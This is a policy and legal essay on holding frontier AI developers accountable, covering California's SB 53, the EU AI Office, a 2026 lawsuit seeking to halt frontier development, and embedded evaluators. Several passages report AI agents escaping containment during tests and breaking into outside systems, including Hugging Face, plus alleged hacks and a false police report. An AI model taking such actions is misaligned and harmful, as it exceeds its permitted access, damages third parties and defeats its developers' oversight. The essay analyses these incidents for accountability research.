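The argument for judging developers by their own commitments starts with their expertise. A rule that named particular tests in 2025 would have been out of date by 2026, but a developer can revise its framework as its models change. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Developers also know in advance what they must do because they wrote the commitments themselves, whereas Anthropic had no such guidance when Lutnick phoned in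 June.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that a breach by OpenAI would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", because the law only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. The penalties give developers a reason to promise less, since precise commitments are much easier to break than a vague promise to "consider appropriate safeguards". A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

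Zhu found that most of the traced changes to such frameworks weakened them, which is consistent with this worry. The finding does not show that the law was the cause, since competition alone could push developers the same way. Publication also creates some pressure against weakening frameworks, because customers, journalists and rival companies can compare them, and a developer with an obviously empty one may lose business. But that pressure is social, and it works only on companies that care about their reputation for safety.

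The Hugging Face case weakens the defence more, because SB 53 is mainly supposed to produce evidence. The most serious loss of control over AI agents then known fell outside the law's reporting rule, and the public learned of it because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. If lawmakers are to postpone firm rules until they have evidence, the reporting threshold needs to be lower. California could lower it without giving up the rest of the law.

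### Could either body reject a framework?

California's attorney general can sue a developer that publishes no framework, and probably one whose framework skips a required topic. A framework that covered all ten topics but set its danger thresholds absurdly high would be harder to challenge, because SB 53 requires the developer to describe its approach, and describing a bad one can satisfy that requirement. Nobody in California has to approve the framework. Ramzanali and Lenhart point to a contrast in finance, where FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, enforces federal laws as well as the industry's standards, and a government agency oversees and approves its work.

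SB 53's ban on misleading statements is the closest the law comes to having someone outside the company judge a catastrophic-risk claim on its merits, though it does so indirectly. If a developer announces that its model poses no catastrophic risk, the attorney general can argue that the claim is false. Good faith alone is not a defence, because the claim must also have been reasonable in the circumstances. A court would then have to examine the tests behind the claim and hear experts on whether those tests supported it. A developer can reduce its legal risk by claiming less, but it must still publish a summary of its assessments.

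The FTC has a broader power in principle, because the unfairness test covers conduct as well as promises. In a case against the Wyndham hotel group, a federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 that the FTC could treat poor data security as unfair. The agency could argue by analogy that a developer's safeguards are so weak that they are likely to injure consumers. But it would have to prove that likelihood and show that the model's benefits did not outweigh the danger, and both would be very difficult for a harm that has never happened.

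Even a win might not produce a better framework. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to adopt a "reasonable" security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to make an AI model "reasonably safe" would be open to the same challenge. The FTC would need to say which safeguards were missing, and there is no agreement yet on which would be enough.

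California may soon stop relying on developers' own standards. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, from 18 November 2026, sets out recommendations for the state to write baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under these recommendations, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of recursive self-improvement. It could then find a developer's framework inadequate even if the developer had followed it fully. However, the state would need people who can judge what an adequate framework contains, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

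## The European AI Office

The European Union already has several of the powers that California is considering. Its regulator for frontier AI, the AI Office, can demand a developer's documents and test a model itself, and the developer may then have to withdraw the model. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the 2024 AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that a single enforcer avoids the split between 27 national authorities that has slowed enforcement of the EU's data-protection law.

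### Models with systemic risk

The Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model as one that took more than 10^23 computing operations to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The strictest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for dangers that arise from the most advanced capabilities, could seriously harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and could spread widely through products built on the model. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries such a risk, and the Commission can also designate smaller models as carrying it. The Act's threshold is a tenth of California's, and it has no revenue test.

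Article 55 gives the provider of such a model, meaning the company that puts it on the EU market, four duties:

1. Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and mitigate the systemic risks.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

Unlike in California, a developer that follows a poor safety plan can still be in breach, because Article 55 requires it to reduce the risk as well as describe its approach.

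### The code of practice

Article 55 leaves open how a developer should do all this. The details are in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that does not sign must show compliance by other means.

The code's chapter on safety and security, as published in 2025, turns the duties into three kinds of document for the AI Office:

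- The *framework* sets out the levels of risk at which the developer will act, and how it will test for them and respond.
- The *model report*, normally due by the time a model goes on the market, describes the tests and safeguards and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must cover at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people.
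- An *incident report* is due between two and fifteen days after the developer learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm. For a serious cybersecurity breach the limit is five days, even if nobody was hurt.

The first two resemble the safety frameworks and system cards that developers already publish, but they have a named recipient. Officials can ask for the evidence behind a claim and tell the developer they don't accept its reasoning. A signatory still proposes its own limit for acceptable risk, as in California, but in the EU the Office can object that the limit is too high.

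The reporting deadlines allow the EU to learn of an incident from public sources before the developer has to report it. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post. OpenAI may still have met the five-day limit, if the code applied at all. It told the public within about a day of tracing the intrusion to its own agents.

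Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta is still subject to Article 55, and refusing may create extra work for it. Christoph explains that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

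### From a request to a recall

The Commission's powers over these companies escalate, although it does not have to use every step.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Require documents and information | To check whether the provider complies |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with outside experts if it wants them, and require access to the model or its source code | When the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
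| 93 | Require the provider to comply with its duties, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where necessary and appropriate; an order to mitigate a risk must follow from serious concerns that an evaluation has substantiated |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | If the provider breaches its duties, ignores a measure, refuses access or gives misleading answers, whether on purpose or through negligence |

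Suppose a developer's model report understates the model's ability to help with cyberattacks. The Office could ask for the full test results and, if those were not enough, run its own tests. If the tests confirmed the danger, it could open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, who might offer to add safeguards. The Commission can make such an offer legally binding and close the case, much as it does in competition law. Otherwise it can order the safeguards or, in an extreme case, take the model off the EU market.

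Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's owner, would exceed €9 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

A developer also has rights in this procedure that Anthropic lacked in June 2026. Under Article 94, the Commission must give the developer at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure. In urgent cases the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. The developer can also challenge the decision before the EU's General Court and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. Under Article 101, the court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. EU judges usually check complex technical assessments only for manifest errors, so the Commission's assessment of how dangerous a model is would normally stand.

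An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, just before these powers began. It mainly gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendment did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties had applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, as planned.

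### Experts who can raise the alarm

The Act gives outside scientists a formal part in enforcement. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for renewable two-year terms. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, most of them work at universities, and no country may have more than three members. The panel includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Its members elected Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, as chair.

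Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category but has not been placed there. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority and must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission then decides whether to demand information, evaluate the model, require measures or do nothing, which keeps the panel's expert advice separate from the political decision.

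The panel can send an alert directly to the regulator, and no developer can stop it. Thiokol's engineers would have found this useful in 1986, when their warning reached NASA through managers who could withdraw it. But the engineers had data from their own tests, while the panel's members mostly work outside the companies and may have no evidence of a problem with a model in training until its developer discloses one. If a third of its members agree, the panel can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, though it needs some idea of what to ask for.

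Independence is also harder to secure in a small field. Panel member Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for their developers, and another member, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI. Excluding everyone who had worked with a frontier developer would remove many of the people who know how such models fail. The Commission publishes each expert's declaration of interests, so outsiders can at least see these ties.

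The panel does not appear to have issued an alert so far, but it has contributed to an investigation by helping to write the questions.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The requests went to more than 30 companies and followed two tracks, safety and copyright, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions on Article 55.

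By then, agents from developers other than OpenAI had also broken out. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google said that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had never before raised a recall in connection with particular incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

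OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Office documents about their incidents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). With the panel's help, it asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had since changed. This is Bovens's debating stage, since the forum rejected the actors' first accounts and set its own questions, with a fine for refusing to answer.

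The judging stage has barely begun. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not announced a fine or ordered any developer to restrict a model.

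Four months is a short time for the Commission. It opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against the social network X in December 2023, and imposed a fine two years later. Christoph argues that the early cases mattered anyway, because platforms took compliance more seriously once the Commission was asking questions. But a frontier model may be obsolete within a year, so a fine after two years would punish a developer for a model it had already replaced.

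### Whether the Act covers testing

The outcome may depend on Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both escaped during tests, and lawyers have argued that the exemption puts such tests outside the Office's jurisdiction. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

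Article 55 gives the Commission some support because it expressly covers systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That wording would mean little if development were entirely exempt. The facts may also help the Commission. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI had already put Sol on the European market, it could not easily argue that the test took place before release. The other model, a research prototype that did most of the damage, is a harder case for the Commission.

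If the lawyers are right, the Office can judge a finished model but not the process that produced it, so during training a developer would answer mainly to its own managers and board. The EU courts may eventually have to decide whether the Office's powers cover training.

### Expertise joined to authority

Supporters can fairly say that the Office combines expertise with the power to stop a model, which neither the Commerce Department in June nor California clearly did. It receives the developer's evidence, can test the model, has 60 specialists to consult and can order a withdrawal, all under a law that sets out what developers can expect. Its right to judge comes from an act that the elected European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted.

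It has few experts, though. Stan puts the unit that uses these powers at 36 people, roughly one for each company that received a request in August. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for everyone working on AI safety, citing an answer by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. These totals probably include lawyers and administrators as well as engineers. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The panel helps, but its members have other jobs, and the Office faces the same competition for experts as California.

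A small staff also makes the Office more dependent on what developers tell it. So far it has relied on documents, although Article 92 would let it run its own tests. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and separate channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on the models. These channels could reveal what a developer left out, but a whistleblower has to know that something is wrong, and in June 2026 most of OpenAI's staff did not.

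The Commission decides whether to fine a company or recall its model, and its members are politicians who also have trade and foreign policy to consider. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies, and nearly all the leading developers are American. The Commission faces opposite pressure from critics within Europe, who say it enforces the Act too slowly and with too few resources (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Neither kind of pressure has visibly changed a decision, but the Commission has not yet made one that would cost a developer much. Its decisions in the two investigations will be better evidence of whether such pressure influences it.

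The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and few large developers would want to give up European customers to avoid it. But an order to withdraw a model covers only the EU. OpenAI could keep training and using the same model in the United States, and an agent that escaped there could still attack a European company's servers. If anyone can download a model's weights, a recall would not remove the copies already on other people's computers.

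## The November 2026 lawsuit to halt frontier AI development

In *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, filed in November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a court in California to stop five developers from building more capable models. That order would be much broader than removing a model from the EU market, which the European Commission can do, though it may have no power over how a developer trains one. The developers would have to answer to a judge, who can compel evidence and enforce a decision.

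Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for the nonprofits on 12 November in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, and the Alliance for Secure AI. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI (both the company and its foundation) and the AI division of SpaceX.

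### Allegations and admissions

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the July intrusion into Hugging Face. The plaintiffs allege that AI agents also tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. They add that developers were investigating thousands of similar events. They conclude that the companies do not understand their own systems and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

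OpenAI has acknowledged the Hugging Face intrusion, but the plaintiffs cite press reports for the other episodes, which a court would not simply accept as proof. The companies can also dispute the plaintiffs' inference about control. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, points out that failing to understand a system fully is different from being unable to control it. Doctors can manage the risk of a medicine even though nobody can predict exactly what it will do in every patient.

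The plaintiffs also rely on the developers' own warnings. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Two days before the plaintiffs sued, Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

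A court can easily establish that the companies and their leaders made these statements, but not that the statements are correct. Amodei was talking about AI in general, not about Anthropic's next model. Companies also have a reason to describe the worst case to investors, because a full warning makes it harder for shareholders to sue them later.

### The legal theory and the order

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The word "unlawful" gives it a very wide scope, because a business that breaks almost any other law also breaks this one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful:

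- recursive self-improvement;
- building AI that matches human intelligence (artificial general intelligence) or surpasses it (superintelligence);
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain.

Hacking is already a crime, though prosecutors normally have to show that someone intended it. No California statute bans recursive self-improvement or superintelligence, so the plaintiffs need another basis for claiming that these practices are illegal. They argue that the developers are creating a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a whole community, such as factory pollution or a blocked road. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege danger to public health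 and interference with property, including computer systems.

According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want an order that would bar each defendant from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best system on the day of filing. The order would also bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. Existing products could stay on sale.

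Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint. The developers will probably begin with a *demurrer*, an argument that the plaintiffs would have no case even if all their allegations were true. If the judge agrees, the case could end without anyone presenting evidence about AI.

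### A loss of money or property

Until 2004, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on the public's behalf. After complaints that lawyers were using it to extract settlements from small businesses, voters approved Proposition 64, which limits private suits to plaintiffs who have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Fear of extinction does not meet this test, so the plaintiffs point to their own budgets, saying that Irreplaceable moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks.

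California's Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind in 2023. The California Medical Association had spent staff time helping doctors respond to a policy of the insurer Aetna, and the court counted that time as a loss. The court required that the organisation be responding to a threat to a mission it already had, and did not let it count the cost of the lawsuit. Irreplaceable would have to show that these developers' conduct threatened its earlier work. The Alliance for Secure AI may find it harder to show that it diverted any resources, since it exists to work on AI risk.

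California's attorney general, an elected official, could bring the same case on the public's behalf without having lost any money, because the rule requiring a plaintiff to have a stake of its own applies only to private plaintiffs.

Federal courts are stricter, because the constitution limits them to disputes in which the plaintiff has suffered a concrete, personal injury or will imminently suffer one. A future injury must be "certainly impending", or there must at least be a substantial risk of it. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against the conduct it opposes. That would be a serious problem for the November plaintiffs if they were in federal court.

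Two earlier suits against OpenAI failed for lack of standing. In the first, summarised in Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024), news publishers argued that ChatGPT was likely to reproduce their articles without copyright information. The second was much closer to the November 2026 suit. Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii resident with a law degree, asked for an order keeping OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted certain safety measures (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025).

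Hunt argued that expertise in AI safety created a personal stake. According to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the judge disagreed and dismissed the case, but let Hunt amend most of the claims. Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reported that Hunt did so and asked for a restraining order, and that in October 2025 the judge told OpenAI to respond.

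The federal rule works oddly for a danger that threatens everyone. A person who fears extinction has the same complaint as everyone else, whereas a factory's neighbour can show an injury that other people do not share. But judges have a good reason for the rule, because without it anyone could ask a court to change a policy they disliked.

### Proving a harm in advance

To obtain a permanent injunction, the plaintiffs would have to prove that the developers are breaking the law and will probably continue. They would normally also have to show that damages would not be enough, which is easy here because nobody could collect damages after extinction. When deciding whether to issue a temporary order before trial, a California judge weighs how likely the plaintiffs are to win against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

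Courts have traditionally refused to stop a feared nuisance unless the harm is at least probable. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would fail that test, although few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. Weighing the harms instead risks stopping too much. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so a court that simply multiplied probability by deaths could justify halting almost any research with a conceivable route to extinction.

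The plaintiffs have a stronger case on hacking, which has already happened and could well happen again. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a forum post by a non-lawyer, notes that American law mainly tries to stop people from repeating roughly the same dangerous conduct, and that it is hard to decide what counts as the same. The plaintiffs can take encouragement from a 2017 case in which a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment that made former manufacturers of lead paint pay to remove it from homes before it poisoned more children. But in that case, doctors already knew how lead harmed children, and the paint was already in the homes.

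If a judge based an order on the hacking, the order would have to fit that harm. Requiring better containment and monitoring might be enough, whereas a freeze on all more capable models would also stop work unrelated to cyberattacks. Relying on the hacking could also let the judge decide the case without ruling on the catastrophic-risk claim.

The order would also have to be clear enough for the companies to know when they were breaking it. "More capable" has no agreed meaning for a model that is better at chemistry but worse at programming. The judge would need to consider rivals too, because an injunction would bind these five developers wherever they worked, but a Chinese laboratory could carry on and overtake them.

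### A question for lawmakers

A judge in California can decline to decide an unfair-competition case, which lawyers call *abstention*, if it would require the court to settle complex economic policy, take over a regulator's work or supervise an unusually burdensome order. In 2001 an appeals court abstained from a dispute over how a health insurer shared financial risk with care providers, because a ruling would have drawn judges into the economics of healthcare. A freeze on frontier AI would involve national security, competition with China and the pace of scientific research, which all seem at least as far from a judge's usual work as healthcare economics.

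The developers can also argue that California's legislature already considered catastrophic risk when it passed SB 53, which requires large developers to assess and disclose the risk but does not forbid them from building dangerous models. Under a 1999 California Supreme Court decision, nobody can use the Unfair Competition Law to challenge conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted.

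That decision also helps the plaintiffs, because the court said that a legislature does not permit something merely by failing to ban it. They can also argue that judges in nuisance cases have always weighed a useful activity against the harm it does to others, and that no agency in California can halt a dangerous model if the court declines to. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September 2026 that calls for companies to commission outside safety checks but has no penalties or binding timetable.

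Courts are less willing to abstain when a statute supplies the standard. In 2012 an appeals court let a case about nursing homes go ahead because the law fixed the minimum number of nursing hours per patient, and a judge only had to apply it. No law sets a maximum safe level of AI capability, so the judge in San Francisco would have to invent that limit, which makes abstention a serious risk for the plaintiffs.

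### Experts on an unprecedented event

If the case reaches trial, the judge must decide which experts may testify. California's Supreme Court held in 2012 that judges should exclude speculative expert opinions. The expert in that case had estimated that a small dental-implant company lost between $220 million and more than $1 billion in profits, by assuming it would have become an industry leader. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the estimate. Federal judges have a similar duty, and ask whether anyone can test the expert's method, how often it gives wrong answers and whether other specialists accept it.

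An estimate that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone does badly on these questions. Nobody can measure its error rate, because the event would happen at most once. An expert who testified that the risk was negligible would have the same problem. Feynman could at least check NASA's conflicting estimates against the record of earlier rocket flights.

Experts could testify more easily about narrower matters, such as how an agent escaped, which safeguards failed and whether other industries would tolerate such failures. The court could admit the executives' warnings without applying the standards for expert evidence, because a party's own statement is generally admissible against that party. The plaintiffs could therefore use Amodei's 25 per cent figure against Anthropic, but not automatically against Google or Meta.

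If the judge excluded both sides' estimates, the developers would win, because the plaintiffs have to prove their case. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar burden the night before the Challenger launch, when they had to prove that launching was unsafe.

### The collider cases

Judges have dealt with a claim about the end of the world before. In 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the French-Swiss border. They feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth, according to Conflict of Laws' *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*. They sued CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider, and several American agencies that had helped pay for it. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reports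 that the plaintiffs complained that CERN and its backers had not shown the machine to be safe.

The judge, Helen Gillmor, dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction. The plaintiffs had relied on an American environmental law that covers major federal projects, and the United States had paid for only a small part of this one. On appeal, in a brief filed by the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), physicists including two Nobel prize winners told the court that the plaintiffs had misinterpreted the physicists' earlier submission as support.

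In 2010 the appeals court upheld the dismissal. It found that Wagner had not shown a "credible threat of harm", and that an order against the American government would achieve nothing because the government did not control the collider (ruling reprinted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court*, 2010). Germany's constitutional court rejected a similar complaint that year. It held that the complainant had to explain how the experiments could cause the supposed disaster, however large that disaster would be.

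The collider has run at high energy since 2010 without creating a dangerous black hole, so the dismissals did no damage. But neither American court had found that the machine was safe, and both would have ruled much the same way if Wagner had been right.

The AI plaintiffs have a stronger case than Wagner did in several ways. They are in a state court, the companies they want to restrain are the defendants, and some of those companies have admitted that their agents attacked outsiders. Several AI executives also say that there is a danger, whereas CERN's physicists said that there was none. These admissions and warnings make the danger more credible than the black hole Wagner feared, but the plaintiffs would still have to connect a hacked server to the deaths of billions of people.

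Eric Johnson, an American law professor, argued in a 2009 article, *The Black Hole Case*, that courts should not give up on such cases. He accepted that a judge could not check the physics, and that expert witnesses would not solve the problem because many people who understood particle physics depended on the collider for their careers. He proposed that the judge instead assess the reliability of the people and institutions vouching for the collider's safety. A judge can ask whether the theory behind an assurance is settled, whether the calculations may contain mistakes, and whether money, ambition or group loyalty could have affected the result.

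Johnson used the changes in CERN's safety assurances as an example. Physicists first considered the collider too weak to produce black holes. When newer theories suggested it might produce them, the physicists answered that any black hole would evaporate at once. They later added an argument from the survival of dense stars, in case the evaporation theory was wrong. Each answer may have been sound, but a judge could see that the reasons had changed while the conclusion stayed the same, and could therefore trust it somewhat less.

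Much of the evidence about AI developers suits this method. A judge doesn't need to know how a language model works to understand that OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert, or that people who own shares in a company decide whether its model is safe. The judge would have to examine the plaintiffs' experts in the same way, since researchers who have built their careers on AI risk may also have trouble changing their minds.

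Johnson's method measures how far to trust an assurance, though, and an unreliable institution can still be right. A judge who found OpenAI's tests careless would not know whether the chance of catastrophe was one in ten or one in a million. The method would work better for deciding whether to require a developer to obtain an independent review than for deciding whether to halt development.

### Harm already done

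Even a full trial may leave the main question open. In 2024 Musk, who had co-founded and funded OpenAI, sued Altman and others, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a federal court dismissed the case because Musk had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the mission. The trial did make them answer questions under oath, which the board had not achieved when it dismissed Altman in 2023.

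The November plaintiffs may lose because the worst harm they describe has not happened. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported similar doubts among lawyers about suing before a disaster. A defense that the plaintiffs sued too late is unlikely to succeed, since the conduct they challenge is still going on.

Courts can deal more easily with harm that has already happened to an identifiable person. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her son. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* calls this the first wrongful-death case against an AI chatbot company. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The case concerned a particular child, his conversations with the chatbot and his death, so the court did not have to estimate the risk of an unprecedented event.

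Some plaintiffs also ask courts to prevent future harm, but harm of a kind that someone has already suffered. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe asked the same San Francisco court for an emergency order against OpenAI. She alleged that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her, and that the danger would increase once he regained access to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. In her *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO (2026)*, she asked the judge to make OpenAI block that one user and check that he had not opened new accounts, which a judge could order without forming a view on the future of AI.

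State attorneys general have cited past harm in seeking control over future models. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had given information to school shooters and guidance on self-harm to children. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI answered that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that any standards should cover the whole industry. Claims Journal reported in November that the judge had not yet ruled.

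Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They want financial penalties for past harm and a court order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. The states don't share the nonprofits' problem with standing, but they still have to explain why a chatbot's advice to a teenager justifies restricting a model that nobody has built.

### What a court can find out

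A court's main advantage over the public is its power to compel evidence. If the November case survives the demurrer, the plaintiffs can demand internal test results, incident logs and messages, and question executives and engineers under oath. Cross-examination would be especially useful on catastrophic risk, because a lawyer could ask Amodei how he reconciles a 25 per cent chance of disaster with Anthropic's decision to release a model, and he could not answer with a prepared statement. The judge could still review any evidence sealed to protect trade secrets or security.

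The developers would also get a fairer hearing than Anthropic did in June 2026, when the commerce secretary acted on evidence he did not set out in writing. A judge has to hear both sides and give reasons, and the losing side can appeal. Neither the president nor California's governor can dismiss the judge for a decision they dislike.

Courts are slow, and appeals could outlast several generations of models. Courts can also consider only the disputes that people bring to them, and different plaintiffs can make opposing demands. In September 2026 a separate antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). A developer could have to defend itself in one court for developing AI too fast and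 in another for developing it too slowly, and no judge would be responsible for the policy as a whole.

Others object that private groups should not have this power at all. Sean Radomski, a lawyer who opposes some private suits under environmental law, prefers that the government enforce such rules because it "remains accountable to the people" (Fortune, 2026). The objection has some force here, since nobody elected Public Citizen and its case could affect hundreds of millions of users. However, California's legislature gave private groups the right to sue, and in 2004 the state's voters narrowed that right instead of abolishing it. A judge would also still have to decide whether to grant the order.

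The judge would still be a generalist choosing between experts whom the two sides had selected and paid. California law partly remedies this by letting the judge appoint an independent expert to investigate and report. That expert would need to understand frontier models and how the developers test them, but not depend on any of the companies for work.

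## Independent evaluators placed inside the developers

A judge looking for such an expert would find few candidates and no professional register. AI research has many experts but lacks the institutions through which doctors and engineers answer to one another. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI partly made up for this by letting outside evaluators work in their offices and see unpublished evidence. These evaluators understand frontier models better than most officials or judges do, but they need the developers' permission to be there.

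### What a profession can do to its members

Medicine in the United Kingdom shows what professional accountability requires, and how little of it AI research has.

| | Medicine in the UK | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A doctor needs a licence from the General Medical Council (GMC) | An employer can hire anyone |
| Code | The GMC's code binds every doctor | Bodies such as the Association for Computing Machinery have codes, but researchers need not join |
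| Peer review | Doctors have regular appraisals and must renew their licence every five years | Reviewers check papers that researchers submit for publication, not unpublished work or decisions to release a model |
| Tribunal | A tribunal can suspend doctors or strike them off | An association can expel a member, who can carry on in the same job |

A profession's other rules carry force because members who break them can be expelled. In 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people, and Missouri later revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design. An AI researcher who misreported a safety test might lose their job, but a rival developer could hire them straight away.

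Licensing is less strict in engineering than in medicine. Many American states don't require engineers who work for manufacturers to have a licence. The body that sets the US licensing exams for engineers introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

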